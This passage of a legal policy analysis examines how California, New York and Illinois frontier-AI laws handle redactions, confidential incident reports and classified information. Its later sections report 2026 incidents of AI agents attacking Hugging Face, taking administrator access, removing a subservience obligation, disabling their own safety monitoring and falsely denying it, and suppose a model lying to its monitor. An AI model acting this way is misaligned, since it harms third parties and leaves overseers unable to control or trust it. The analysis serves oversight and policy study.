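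The agency has to agree to the term, and the developer is exempt only from the duties that conflict with it. The contract must also be directly between the developer and a federal entity. If a developer supplies its model through a defence contractor or a software reseller, section 5(d) does not cover its agreement with that company.

Testing agreements may cause problems more often than defence projects. If OpenAI's commitment to work with CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, were a binding contract that kept the findings secret, OpenAI could argue that it does not have to summarise them in its transparency report, even for a model that millions of people use.

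In New York and Illinois, a federal contract cannot by itself exempt a developer from a state duty. The developer would have to argue that the Constitution protects its federal work from the state's rules, and the law on this is unsettled. Rubenstein (2021) argues that the Supremacy Clause was designed for conflicts between two governments, not between a state and a private company doing federal work, and that the Supreme Court's precedents on the latter are scattered and poorly theorised.

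Recent litigation over immigration detention raises the same issue. The GEO Group, which runs a detention centre in Washington State under a federal contract, had won an injunction against parts of a state law protecting detainees' health and safety. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the federal appeals court for the region lifted the injunction and returned the case to the lower court. In its July 2026 *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, GEO asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling on the state's regulation of the centre, arguing that Washington was trying to dictate federal policy by targeting contractors. An AI developer would find that argument harder to make against New York or Illinois, whose laws apply to frontier developers whether or not they work for the government.

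## Withholding sensitive passages from published safety documents

The redaction clause lets any frontier developer remove sensitive passages from the documents it has to publish, whereas only a developer with a federal contract can use California's contract clause. The redaction clause appears in nearly identical wording in section 22757.12(f) of SB 53, section 1421(5) of the RAISE Act and section 10(g) of the Illinois act.

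### What a developer may remove

The California Legislature allows redactions that are "necessary" for any of these purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with another federal or state law.

The developer decides which redactions are necessary. It does not need a state official's approval or a federal agency's agreement that the passage bears on national security. SB 53 does not define national security or tie it to the government's classification system, so a company can withhold an unclassified test result if publishing it would help a hostile country. Classified information also qualifies under the ground for complying with federal or state law, because federal law already forbids the company to publish it.

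A developer that removes a passage must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, and keep the removed text for five years. The act doesn't say when the five years begin, but the natural reading is that they begin on the date of publication. Some models may stay in use for more than five years, so a developer could lawfully discard the text while people were still using the model.

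A developer may explain a redaction in less detail when the explanation itself would be dangerous. If a company announced that it had removed a paragraph about an unrepaired flaw in the system guarding its model weights, thieves would learn that the flaw existed. The company could instead say that it had removed a paragraph about security. In an extreme case, the law's wording might excuse a developer from marking a redaction at all, but a mark without an explanation will seldom do any harm.

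The clause covers only documents that a developer publishes: its framework, any revised version with the reasons for the change, its transparency reports and, in Illinois, its audit reports. It does not cover incident reports or internal-use summaries, which go to the state in confidence. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists those assessments among the documents that a developer could redact. Later amendments made the assessments confidential, so the clause no longer covers them.

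Redacting a framework also hides commitments that a large developer must keep. Nothing in the acts limits the duty to comply with a framework to the parts the public can read, but outsiders can't tell when a company has broken a commitment they have never seen. If the company weakened a redacted passage, the published version could look unchanged. The company would have to publish a justification for any material change, but it could redact that too.

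### Who can challenge a redaction

The ban on misleading statements limits how a developer can use redactions, because removing part of a finding can make the rest misleading. For example, a company might report that its model failed nine out of ten tests of weapons knowledge, but redact a sentence explaining that the test it passed was the only one that resembled a real attack. The remaining text would be true, but it would make the model seem less dangerous than the full results suggest. Giving a false reason for a redaction could also break the ban.

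The ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it does not mention omissions. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, however, prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in safety documents. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces that version as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

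A state's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A framework with unnecessary or unexplained redactions probably isn't compliant, though this isn't explicit in the acts. A developer that destroyed the redacted text too early would break the law, but the acts don't clearly set a penalty for this. The main penalties don't apply to smaller developers, who can also redact their transparency reports.

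Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives the state an express right to see what a developer has removed. The five-year rule would make little sense if nobody could ever ask for the text, and the state has ordinary ways to get it. An Attorney General who sued could ask the court to order the company to produce it, and attorneys general also have general powers to investigate businesses. But an official who has seen only a gap and a one-line explanation may have no reason to start an investigation.

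New York could partly solve this by making a rule. The amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026) lets the new AI office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could argue that it should receive the complete version because the redaction clause applies to published documents, but the amendment doesn't settle the point. The amendment exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, but not frameworks, from public-records requests, so only the general exemptions in New York's records law would protect a complete framework held by the office.

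Employees are another check on redactions in California and Illinois, where whistleblower rules cover staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are among the people most likely to know what a company has redacted.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers these checks too weak. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was writing about the law in general, but its criticism applies especially to redactions, because a journalist can't compare a company's conduct with text the company has removed.

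### Leaving things out without redacting them

A developer seldom needs the redaction clause to keep something out of a published document. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of risk assessments and their results, and a framework describing how the company "approaches" each subject. A company that publishes a two-paragraph summary of a forty-page internal assessment has not redacted the rest, so it doesn't have to describe what it left out, give a reason, or keep the full assessment for five years. A company with an awkward finding therefore has some reason to leave it out of the summary instead of marking a redaction and explaining it.

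This is partly a result of how the bill changed. In July 2025, SB 53 still required developers to publish a safety protocol written "in specific detail" and the results of risk assessments, not just summaries of them. It also required them to disclose any limits they placed on what outside assessors could tell the public or the government. Later amendments simplified the disclosure requirements, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The redaction clause stayed almost the same, but the documents it applied to could now be much less detailed.

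New York requires detailed frameworks, so a company that was deliberately vague about a sensitive subject would risk a violation. It therefore has more reason to write the passage in detail, redact it and explain why. This difference applies only to frameworks, since New York's transparency reports also consist of summaries.

How much detail California should expect is still unresolved. Ziosi and colleagues list it among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. If California asked for more detail, developers would probably redact more, but readers would at least know roughly what was missing.

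### Example: a biological-weapons threshold

Suppose a new model crosses the capability threshold for biological weapons in a large developer's framework. The company drafts a transparency report with two statements about this, then publishes one statement and redacts the other.

| Part of the report | Wording |
|---|---|
| Published statement | "We treat a model as high-risk if it makes people without specialist training much more likely to succeed in producing a known pathogen than a search engine would. This model crossed that threshold." |
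| Redacted statement | "The model helped novices most with [two named laboratory steps], at which nearly everyone without the model failed." |
| Published justification | "We removed one sentence naming the laboratory steps with which the model helped novices most. Publishing it could help someone plan an attack, so we withheld it to protect public safety and national security. The sentence supports the conclusion above and does not qualify it." |

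The published statement describes what the company measures and what it found, without helping anyone make a pathogen. Developers already publish statements like this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an April 2025 OpenAI document as saying that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry but could not give novices enough help to develop novel weapons.

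The redacted sentence is more dangerous because an attacker could learn from it where amateurs usually fail and which parts of the work to ask the model about. If the same information were already easy to find in the scientific literature, it would be hard to argue that removing it was necessary.

The justification is adequate because it identifies the kind of information removed, the harm that publication could cause and the legal grounds. The acts don't require the final sentence, but it is useful because without it readers can't tell whether the hidden text undermines the visible conclusion. "Redacted for national security" would not be enough here, because it gives a legal ground without describing the kind of information removed, and the company can safely say more.

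Other parts of the assessment are harder to classify. Suppose the company considers the threshold crossed when novices succeed twice as often with the model as without it. Hiding that figure would not obviously protect anyone. It would also weaken a useful check that the committee pointed out, in which outside experts test a model against a published threshold to see whether the developer's report was accurate.

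Some test questions may contain dangerous information, which is a good reason to withhold them. A company may also want to keep questions secret so that future models don't learn the answers during training, which would spoil the test. That reason is scientifically sensible, but the acts don't list it as a ground for withholding, so the company would have to show that the questions were trade secrets.

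The company might also want to remove the sentence saying that the model crossed the threshold. Avoiding bad publicity would not be a lawful reason. The company could argue that attackers would learn from the sentence which model to use. But the acts specifically require a summary of the results, and that requirement would achieve little if a developer could redact the main result whenever it was alarming.

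### What officials could see under earlier bills

Two earlier bills gave state officials much better access. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and send the same version to the Attorney General. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the Attorney General could then ask for the complete protocol. The same rules applied to the annual audit report, and the bill exempted both documents from public-records requests.

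The original RAISE Act gave the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services access to a developer's safety documents on request. The developer could withhold a passage from them only "to the extent required by federal law". It could therefore withhold classified information from officials without clearance, but not trade secrets. Unlike SB 1047, the original RAISE Act had no public-records exemption of its own for the documents officials obtained.

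| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a redaction | "Reasonably necessary" | "Necessary" | "Necessary" | "Necessary" |
| Names national security as a ground | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer must explain the redaction publicly | No | No | Yes, as far as is safe | Yes, as far as is safe |
| State's express right to the removed text | Yes, on request | Yes, on request, unless federal law forbids it | None | None, but auditors see it |
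| How long the developer keeps the text | While the model is available, plus five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years | Five years; for audit reports, while the model is deployed plus five years |

Listing national security as a ground for redaction probably made little difference to what a developer could withhold. Both earlier bills allowed redactions for public safety and for information that other laws made confidential, and those grounds would have covered most of the same material. The original RAISE Act also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers.

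The larger change was in who could check the developer's decision. The earlier bills let officials read the removed text, but the current laws give them no express right to it. The public now gets an explanation, which the earlier bills did not provide, but a company can write a plausible explanation for a bad redaction, and people can't detect this without reading the removed text.

California's lawmakers may have been more concerned with business secrets than with national security. Senator Scott Wiener's office said companies would publish their documents "in redacted form to protect intellectual property" and did not mention national security in that sentence. The July 2025 summary of SB 53 listed no right for officials to see unredacted documents, so the bill either never had that provision or lost it before the main round of amendments that September.

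The current laws, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, are also looser about trade secrets because they don't define the term. Of the earlier bills, SB 1047 used the definition in California's Civil Code, and the original RAISE Act required that the information have economic value because others don't know it and that the company take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court would probably borrow a definition from elsewhere in state law, but until one does, a company has more room to call something a trade secret merely because publishing it would be inconvenient.

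### Illinois's auditors

Illinois lets the developer's annual auditor, rather than an official, see the unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site, restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to take material away, and impose a duty of confidentiality.

Illinois requires the auditor to check compliance with all of section 10, including the redaction clause. The auditor should therefore examine whether each redaction was necessary and whether the developer explained it properly. Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to do this.

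The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Officials may request access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see.

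If an auditor concluded that a redaction was unjustified, the developer would control how much of that criticism reached the state. The developer could probably defend removing the details, since they might reveal the sensitive text. Removing the conclusion itself would be much harder to defend, and a published summary that omitted it could violate the ban on misleading statements. However, officials could challenge the omission only if they learned that the criticism existed.

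Another provision suggests that Illinois legislators expected the state to obtain a complete report in some cases. It exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report, and any of the auditor's notes and working papers, held by the Attorney General or the agency. The act doesn't explain how they would get these documents. A developer might hand them over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain them in an investigation.

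The arrangement addresses the secrecy concern fairly well, since having a single auditor read documents on the company's premises creates less risk of a leak than sending copies to state agencies. Whether it prevents unjustified redactions depends on the auditor. The act bars the developer from tying the auditor's payment to the result, but Bullock's concern about undemanding auditors still applies.

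### Redactions since January 2026

The best-documented redactions of the past year come from Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

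Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports under its own safety policy, and some contain marked redactions. The contents list of its February 2026 *Risk Report* has an entry labeled only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents where they differ from the report, so the redaction clause may not apply to this appendix, but the risk reports are still useful evidence of how a developer decides what to remove.

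Anthropic said it removed passages from its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 because some would directly increase the risk of misuse and others would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It made the removed text available to its technical staff and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. It said it would ask all reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

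These reasons don't exactly match the grounds in SB 53. Commercially sensitive information is a broader category than trade secrets, so the second reason would not always justify a redaction under the act. But Anthropic also weighed the commercial harm against the public benefit of disclosure, which SB 53 does not require. The act lets a company redact a trade secret no matter how useful it would be to the public, as long as what remains isn't misleading.

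METR, an outside reviewer, examined an earlier Anthropic report before SB 53 took effect and found its redactions "justified on balance" (METR 2025). It later received an unredacted version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which contained five passages missing from the public version (METR 2026). This kind of review answers the question that California's law leaves open, because someone outside the company reads the removed text. But Anthropic arranged it voluntarily.

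A later review shows that a developer can leave out substantial evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

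Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people surveyed believed the model met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had initially given answers that suggested otherwise, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published statement was inaccurate. METR also saw the survey's wording. The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50 per cent chance of meeting the threshold within three months, which is weak support for a claim that the risk is very low.

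METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of other evidence, and expected the company to correct the statement about the survey. The error didn't come from a redaction, so rules on redactions would not have exposed it. METR found it because Anthropic answered its questions and shared unpublished material. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

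There appears to be no published study of redactions under SB 53 and no public complaint about a specific redaction. This is weak evidence that developers are using the clause properly, because a reader who suspects an improper redaction usually has no way to confirm it.

### Too much disclosure or too little

The clause addresses most of the secrecy claim's concern about exposure. No state law forces a developer to publish a dangerous passage, and state officials can't leak the removed text because the developer keeps it. A developer that holds classified information can withhold it from both the public and the state without asking permission.

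A developer can only redact what it recognises as dangerous. Suppose a company's biologists describe a laboratory technique in a transparency report, unaware that a classified government study has identified it as the main obstacle to making a weapon. A federal expert would have removed the description, but the acts do not provide for federal review before publication. The original RAISE Act reflected this limit by allowing redactions for public safety "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks".

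This objection to relying on developers' judgment is fair, but it is weak against these laws in particular. Developers were already publishing safety documents, with the same gaps in their knowledge, before any state required them to. The acts require summaries, which seldom need to describe a technique. A company that is unsure can also consult a federal agency before publishing, and the acts don't prevent it from following the agency's advice.

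There is more reason to worry that developers will withhold too much. The developer decides what to remove, gains from hiding embarrassing findings, and risks a fine that is small compared with its revenue. In California and New York, it can also expect that nobody outside the company will read the removed text unless an employee reports it or the Attorney General investigates. The requirement to explain each redaction helps, mainly because a false explanation could be a violation.

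Most of this risk has little to do with national security, and the original RAISE Act shows that a state can reduce it without demanding classified information. The act would have let officials read everything federal law allowed, including trade secrets. But the state would then have held more copies of sensitive documents, which hackers might steal. Illinois lets auditors read material on the company's premises, and a state might limit the danger of theft by having its own officials inspect the removed text under the same conditions.

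## Confidential reports to state agencies

The redaction clause doesn't cover incident reports or internal-use summaries, so the protection of sensitive material in them depends mostly on how the state handles these documents.

### What developers send, and when

In an incident report, the developer gives the event's date, explains why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, describes it in a "short and plain statement", and states whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The Illinois act omits the last item from its list of what a developer must disclose, but the state's reporting system must collect it.

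None of this requires much technical detail. A company could report that a model had deceived its monitoring system without describing the flaw that the model exploited. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but no state's law requires it to, so if the company barely understood an incident on the third day, the state's files might never describe it fully. New York could fix this by rule, because the State Senate's amendment lets the new AI office consider requiring more information after an incident.

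California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't postpone it by continuing to investigate. California's wording leaves more room to argue about when the developer knew about the incident.

The separate 24-hour warning about an imminent danger can go to a local police force or the FBI instead of Cal OES, which receives the ordinary report, so Cal OES might learn of an emergency two weeks after the police do.

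In California, a large developer can replace the normal three-month schedule for internal-use summaries with another reasonable one by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency has to agree to the change. Each law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that did no assessment in a quarter apparently has nothing to send.

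The summaries are probably the most sensitive documents the states receive. They concern models that perhaps nobody outside the company has used, and they could describe abilities that competitors and foreign intelligence services don't know about.

### How the states protect the reports

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
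| Precautions for internal-use reports | "All necessary" | "All reasonable" | "All necessary" |
| Staff who may see them | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" | Those with "a specific need to know" |
| What the agency may pass on | Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| National-security risks when passing reports on | "Shall strongly consider" | "May consider, at its discretion" | "Shall strongly consider" |
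| First annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

"Need to know" comes from the handling of classified information, where a general clearance doesn't entitle an official to see any particular secret. New York's test is looser, because the office decides whom to authorise. In all three states the access limits apply to reports "related to internal use". That clearly covers the summaries and arguably covers reports of incidents that arose from internal use, in which case the fourth item in an incident report would have some practical effect. Other incident reports have no special access limit.

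All three states exempt both kinds of document from public-records requests, which addresses a16z's complaint about SB 1047. But the exemptions set no penalty for an official who leaks a report, and they may not stop a court from ordering the state to produce one in a lawsuit.

New York's exemption also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. In the bill as printed in January 2026, it covers reports on internal-use risk "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. New York probably copied the reference from California, where the duty is in the transparency section, and didn't update it after moving the duty to the reporting section.

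Unless a later correction changes the number, someone could request the summaries and argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. The argument would probably fail, because Section 1421 requires a framework that describes how the developer assesses risk from internal use, and a court could treat the summaries as reports of assessments made under that section. A court would also be reluctant to read this part of the exemption so narrowly that it covered almost nothing. But a company deciding how frankly to describe an unreleased model would rather not depend on that reasoning, and the legislature could remove the doubt by changing one word.

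The annual reports are the only account of incidents that the agencies must produce for legislators and the governor. They contain anonymised and aggregated information, and an agency must leave out anything that would compromise national security, public safety, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. This ban is absolute, which makes it stricter than the rules on passing reports to other officials. Few companies train frontier models, so even anonymised information can still reveal which company was involved. If a report counted one loss of control in a year when one company's loss of control had been in the news, readers would guess which company it was. Given the ban and the risk of identifying a company, a cautious agency may publish little more than the number of incidents.

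### Passing reports on

In California and Illinois, the Attorney General or the emergency agency may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which would include federal agencies and other states, and perhaps foreign governments. None of the three states has to share these reports with the federal government. If a developer reported a serious deception by one of its models to Cal OES alone, federal agencies would learn of it only if a state official forwarded the report.

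In California and Illinois, officials "shall strongly consider" national security before forwarding a report. An official who forwarded one without considering it would break the law, though one who did consider it could forward the report anyway. New York's wording, "may consider, at its discretion," creates no such duty, so its office could ignore national security altogether and still comply. However, the New York office "shall consider" sending reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the act.

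The difference in wording probably matters less than it seems to. Sending a report to the FBI would usually help national security, so an official who strongly considered national security would have more reason to send it. The risk is greater when a report goes to a legislature, where many members and staff might read it. New York officials have obvious reasons to be careful about that, whether or not a statute requires it.

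The laws also differ in what the agencies may share, which could matter more. New York expressly lets its office pass on internal-use summaries. Illinois mentions only incident reports, and California only incident reports and reports from whistleblowers. Suppose a summary suggested that an unreleased model could help design a dangerous virus, and nobody at Cal OES could judge whether this was right. The law doesn't clearly let Cal OES send the summary to federal biologists. Cal OES could ask the company to send it or to let Cal OES send it, but the company could refuse. This gap is awkward because opponents criticise the laws for bypassing federal experts.

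The federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for classified information and trade secrets, would apply to any report a federal agency received. New York's amendment keeps a forwarded report exempt from New York's records law, but a state can't change the disclosure rules for a federal agency.

### Classified information

None of the three laws expressly lets a developer withhold national-security information from an incident report or an internal-use summary. The Illinois act comes closest, but only for audit reports, which the state receives with redactions. California's contract clause can lift the duty to report if a federal agreement strictly conflicts with that duty. Otherwise a developer must rely on federal law, which makes it a crime to give certain classified information to unauthorised people. A state can't authorise the disclosure, so the developer must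 leave that information out.

In most cases this would be easy, because the state asks for so little detail. It is harder when a classified fact is the reason the incident qualifies. Suppose a model that a company uses internally answers a question about nuclear weapons, then lies to the company's monitoring system to hide the answer. A federal laboratory tells the company's cleared staff that the answer was accurate. That accuracy is classified, and it is also the reason the deception indicates increased catastrophic risk.

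The company could report the date, the deception and the internal use, but it couldn't fully explain why the incident qualified. It would be sensible for the company to say that federal law prevents a fuller explanation and to name the federal agency that has the remaining details. No court has decided whether such a report complies with the state laws. A court would have little choice but to accept it, because otherwise the state would be punishing a company for obeying federal criminal law.

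Nuclear weapons raise a further problem because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. A model could in principle generate restricted information that no government official had reviewed, and an employee might copy it into a state report without knowing it was restricted.

State officials can get security clearances through a programme that President Obama created by executive order in 2010. The Department of Homeland Security runs it, and federal agencies sponsor the state and local officials who take part. Governors can receive classified information without a background investigation. Other officials normally get clearances up to the Secret level, and higher ones case by case. A company can give a cleared official a classified document only if the official needs the information, the federal agency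 that controls it allows the disclosure, and both sides use approved rooms and computer systems, which would exclude a web portal that the public can also use.

States already have some of the channels they would need to receive classified incident reports. Since the September 2001 attacks, they have run "fusion centers", offices where state police and federal analysts share information about threats, and many of these can receive material classified up to Secret. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the SB 53 portal, works with the state's threat assessment centers and the Department of Homeland Security. These arrangements are mainly for sharing warnings about terrorists and hackers. They could probably be used to share a classified account of an AI incident too, but none of the three laws sets up a procedure for it.

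New York moved its reports away from this network. The original RAISE Act would have sent them to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which already deals with terrorism and sensitive security information. The amendment sends them to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department already requires banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but a financial regulator has had less reason to hire staff with security clearances. California moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025, SB 53 still sent incident reports to the Attorney General, and later amendments sent them to Cal OES instead.

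### What Cal OES has built

Cal OES's reporting portal is already working. The agency's public page that links to it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the duty to send internal-use summaries and refers readers to the bill for the rest. The page doesn't explain how serious a deception must be to qualify, how long a summary should be, or what to do with classified information.

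The centre that runs the portal specialises in computer security. State law makes its response team the main unit leading California's detection of cyber threats. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure detect and respond to cyberattacks with AI. In spring 2026 Cal OES was also offering public bodies in the state free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network through which governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks. This experience is useful for judging a break-in by an AI agent, but less so for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

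California's Government Code section 11549.65 separately requires Cal OES to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, and to give the results to the governor. Internal-use summaries could be a valuable source for that analysis.

It's hard to tell how many people do any of this. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gives Cal OES 1,914 positions and $3 billion (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026), but most of the money is for grants and disaster funding, and the agency also deals with earthquakes, fires and emergency communications. At least one person there has specialist knowledge. Michael Chen co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the implementation study by Ziosi and colleagues, while at the University of Oxford, and has since moved to Cal OES. The study lists how to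 prioritize incident information among the choices that California still has to make.

Cal OES has to review every incident report that a developer files, but SB 53 doesn't specify what happens next. Governor Newsom wrote in a signing message quoted by GovTech that the law would empower the state "to act quickly to protect public safety, cybersecurity and national security". Under SB 53 itself, the main way for Cal OES to act quickly is to forward the report to someone else. It can't order a company to investigate, fix or switch off a model.

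No incident report or internal-use summary filed under SB 53 has become public, and Cal OES has published no count. Large developers should have sent several rounds of summaries by now if they kept to the normal schedule. The first official figures on incidents should come in the annual report that Cal OES must produce starting in January 2027.

### The agent incidents of 2026

There have been plenty of incidents to report. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.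 The Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) describes the debate that followed over stronger guardrails.

More cases came out over the following months:

- In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).
- Later that month OpenAI published six cases under a new disclosure framework of its own. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).
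- OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

The California Attorney General adds that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

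But OpenAI may not have had to report any of these to Cal OES. There is no sign that any of them injured anyone or did catastrophic damage, which leaves only the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its own developer.

OpenAI's disclosures of October 2026 are a good test of that category. OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

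To qualify, an incident has to meet each part of the definition:

| What the law requires | Agent that weakened monitoring | Agent that also denied it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained above the computing threshold | Probably | Probably |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | No sign of any | Yes, the false denial |
| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Monitoring weakened, but apparently without deceit | Arguable, because the denial came afterwards |
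| Outside a test designed to provoke deception | Apparently | Apparently |
| In a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | Unclear |

The first case seems to fall outside the law. An agent that openly switches off a safeguard because it misread an instruction is dangerous, but it hasn't deceived anyone. The agent that removed its "obligation to be subservient" would also fall outside the law unless it used deceit to do so.

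The second case is a closer call. OpenAI could argue that the lie didn't subvert the monitoring because the agent had already weakened it. The stronger argument is that hiding a disabled safeguard helps keep it disabled. OpenAI's suggestion that the behaviour was benign doesn't settle the matter, because the definition doesn't mention malice, although "to subvert" does suggest some kind of purpose.

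Whether the developer had to report would depend mostly on whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent could only edit files in a small project, it's hard to see how hiding its actions made a catastrophe more likely. If it could reach the internet and had hacking skills like those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the case for reporting would be strong. A company could also argue that one false denial is weak evidence about a model, and a state official could reply that the category exists to catch models that lie about their monitoring. The developer first decides whether to report, and a large developer that decides wrongly risks a penalty only if the Attorney General finds out.

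Reporting deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or restrain them through prompts (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If a model deceives its monitor, the developer has nothing to report. Outsiders can report incidents themselves, and employees can go to the Attorney General, but the California Legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill.

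California's Attorney General has so far obtained information through subpoenas and a lawsuit. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI may have filed reports with Cal OES, but they would be confidential. The lawsuit suggests that any such reports haven't given the Attorney General complete information.

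### Secrecy and expertise after the first year

The evidence gives limited support to the secrecy claim. The public can't request the reports, the reports need little technical detail, and federal law keeps classified facts out of them. The remaining risk is that someone steals internal-use summaries from a state agency. No such theft is publicly known, but a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to attempt one, and from January 2027 it will have three sets of files to target. That risk is a reason for stronger security and for New York to adopt the other two states' stricter wording. It would justify ending the reports only if they had very little value.

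So far, the states have had more trouble getting information than protecting it. The Attorney General's complaint is about missing details, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Even OpenAI, which in 2024 wanted these risks left to federal agencies, said in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

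The claim about expertise is stronger. Receiving a four-part report takes no special skill, but deciding whether a developer was right not to file one does. An official checking the October case would have to know what the agent could access, which safeguards it weakened, and what a model with those abilities might do unobserved. This requires knowledge of AI and computer security rather than secret intelligence, and a state can hire people with that knowledge. A report about biological or nuclear weapons would be different, because the relevant facts might be classified and the best specialists would probably work for the federal government.

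California may soon need much more of this expertise. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The state's Government Operations Agency drew up recommendations in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES, and these appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, have the state set minimum safety standards, and let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency.

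Wider reporting would address many of the problems the 2026 incidents exposed. It would also bring in many more reports, most of them about events that hurt nobody, and Cal OES staff would have to pick out the few that mattered. Using the shutdown power would be harder still, because an official would have to judge the danger correctly, perhaps within hours, and a short and plain statement from the developer would provide little information for that decision.

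## Complying through an equivalent federal standard

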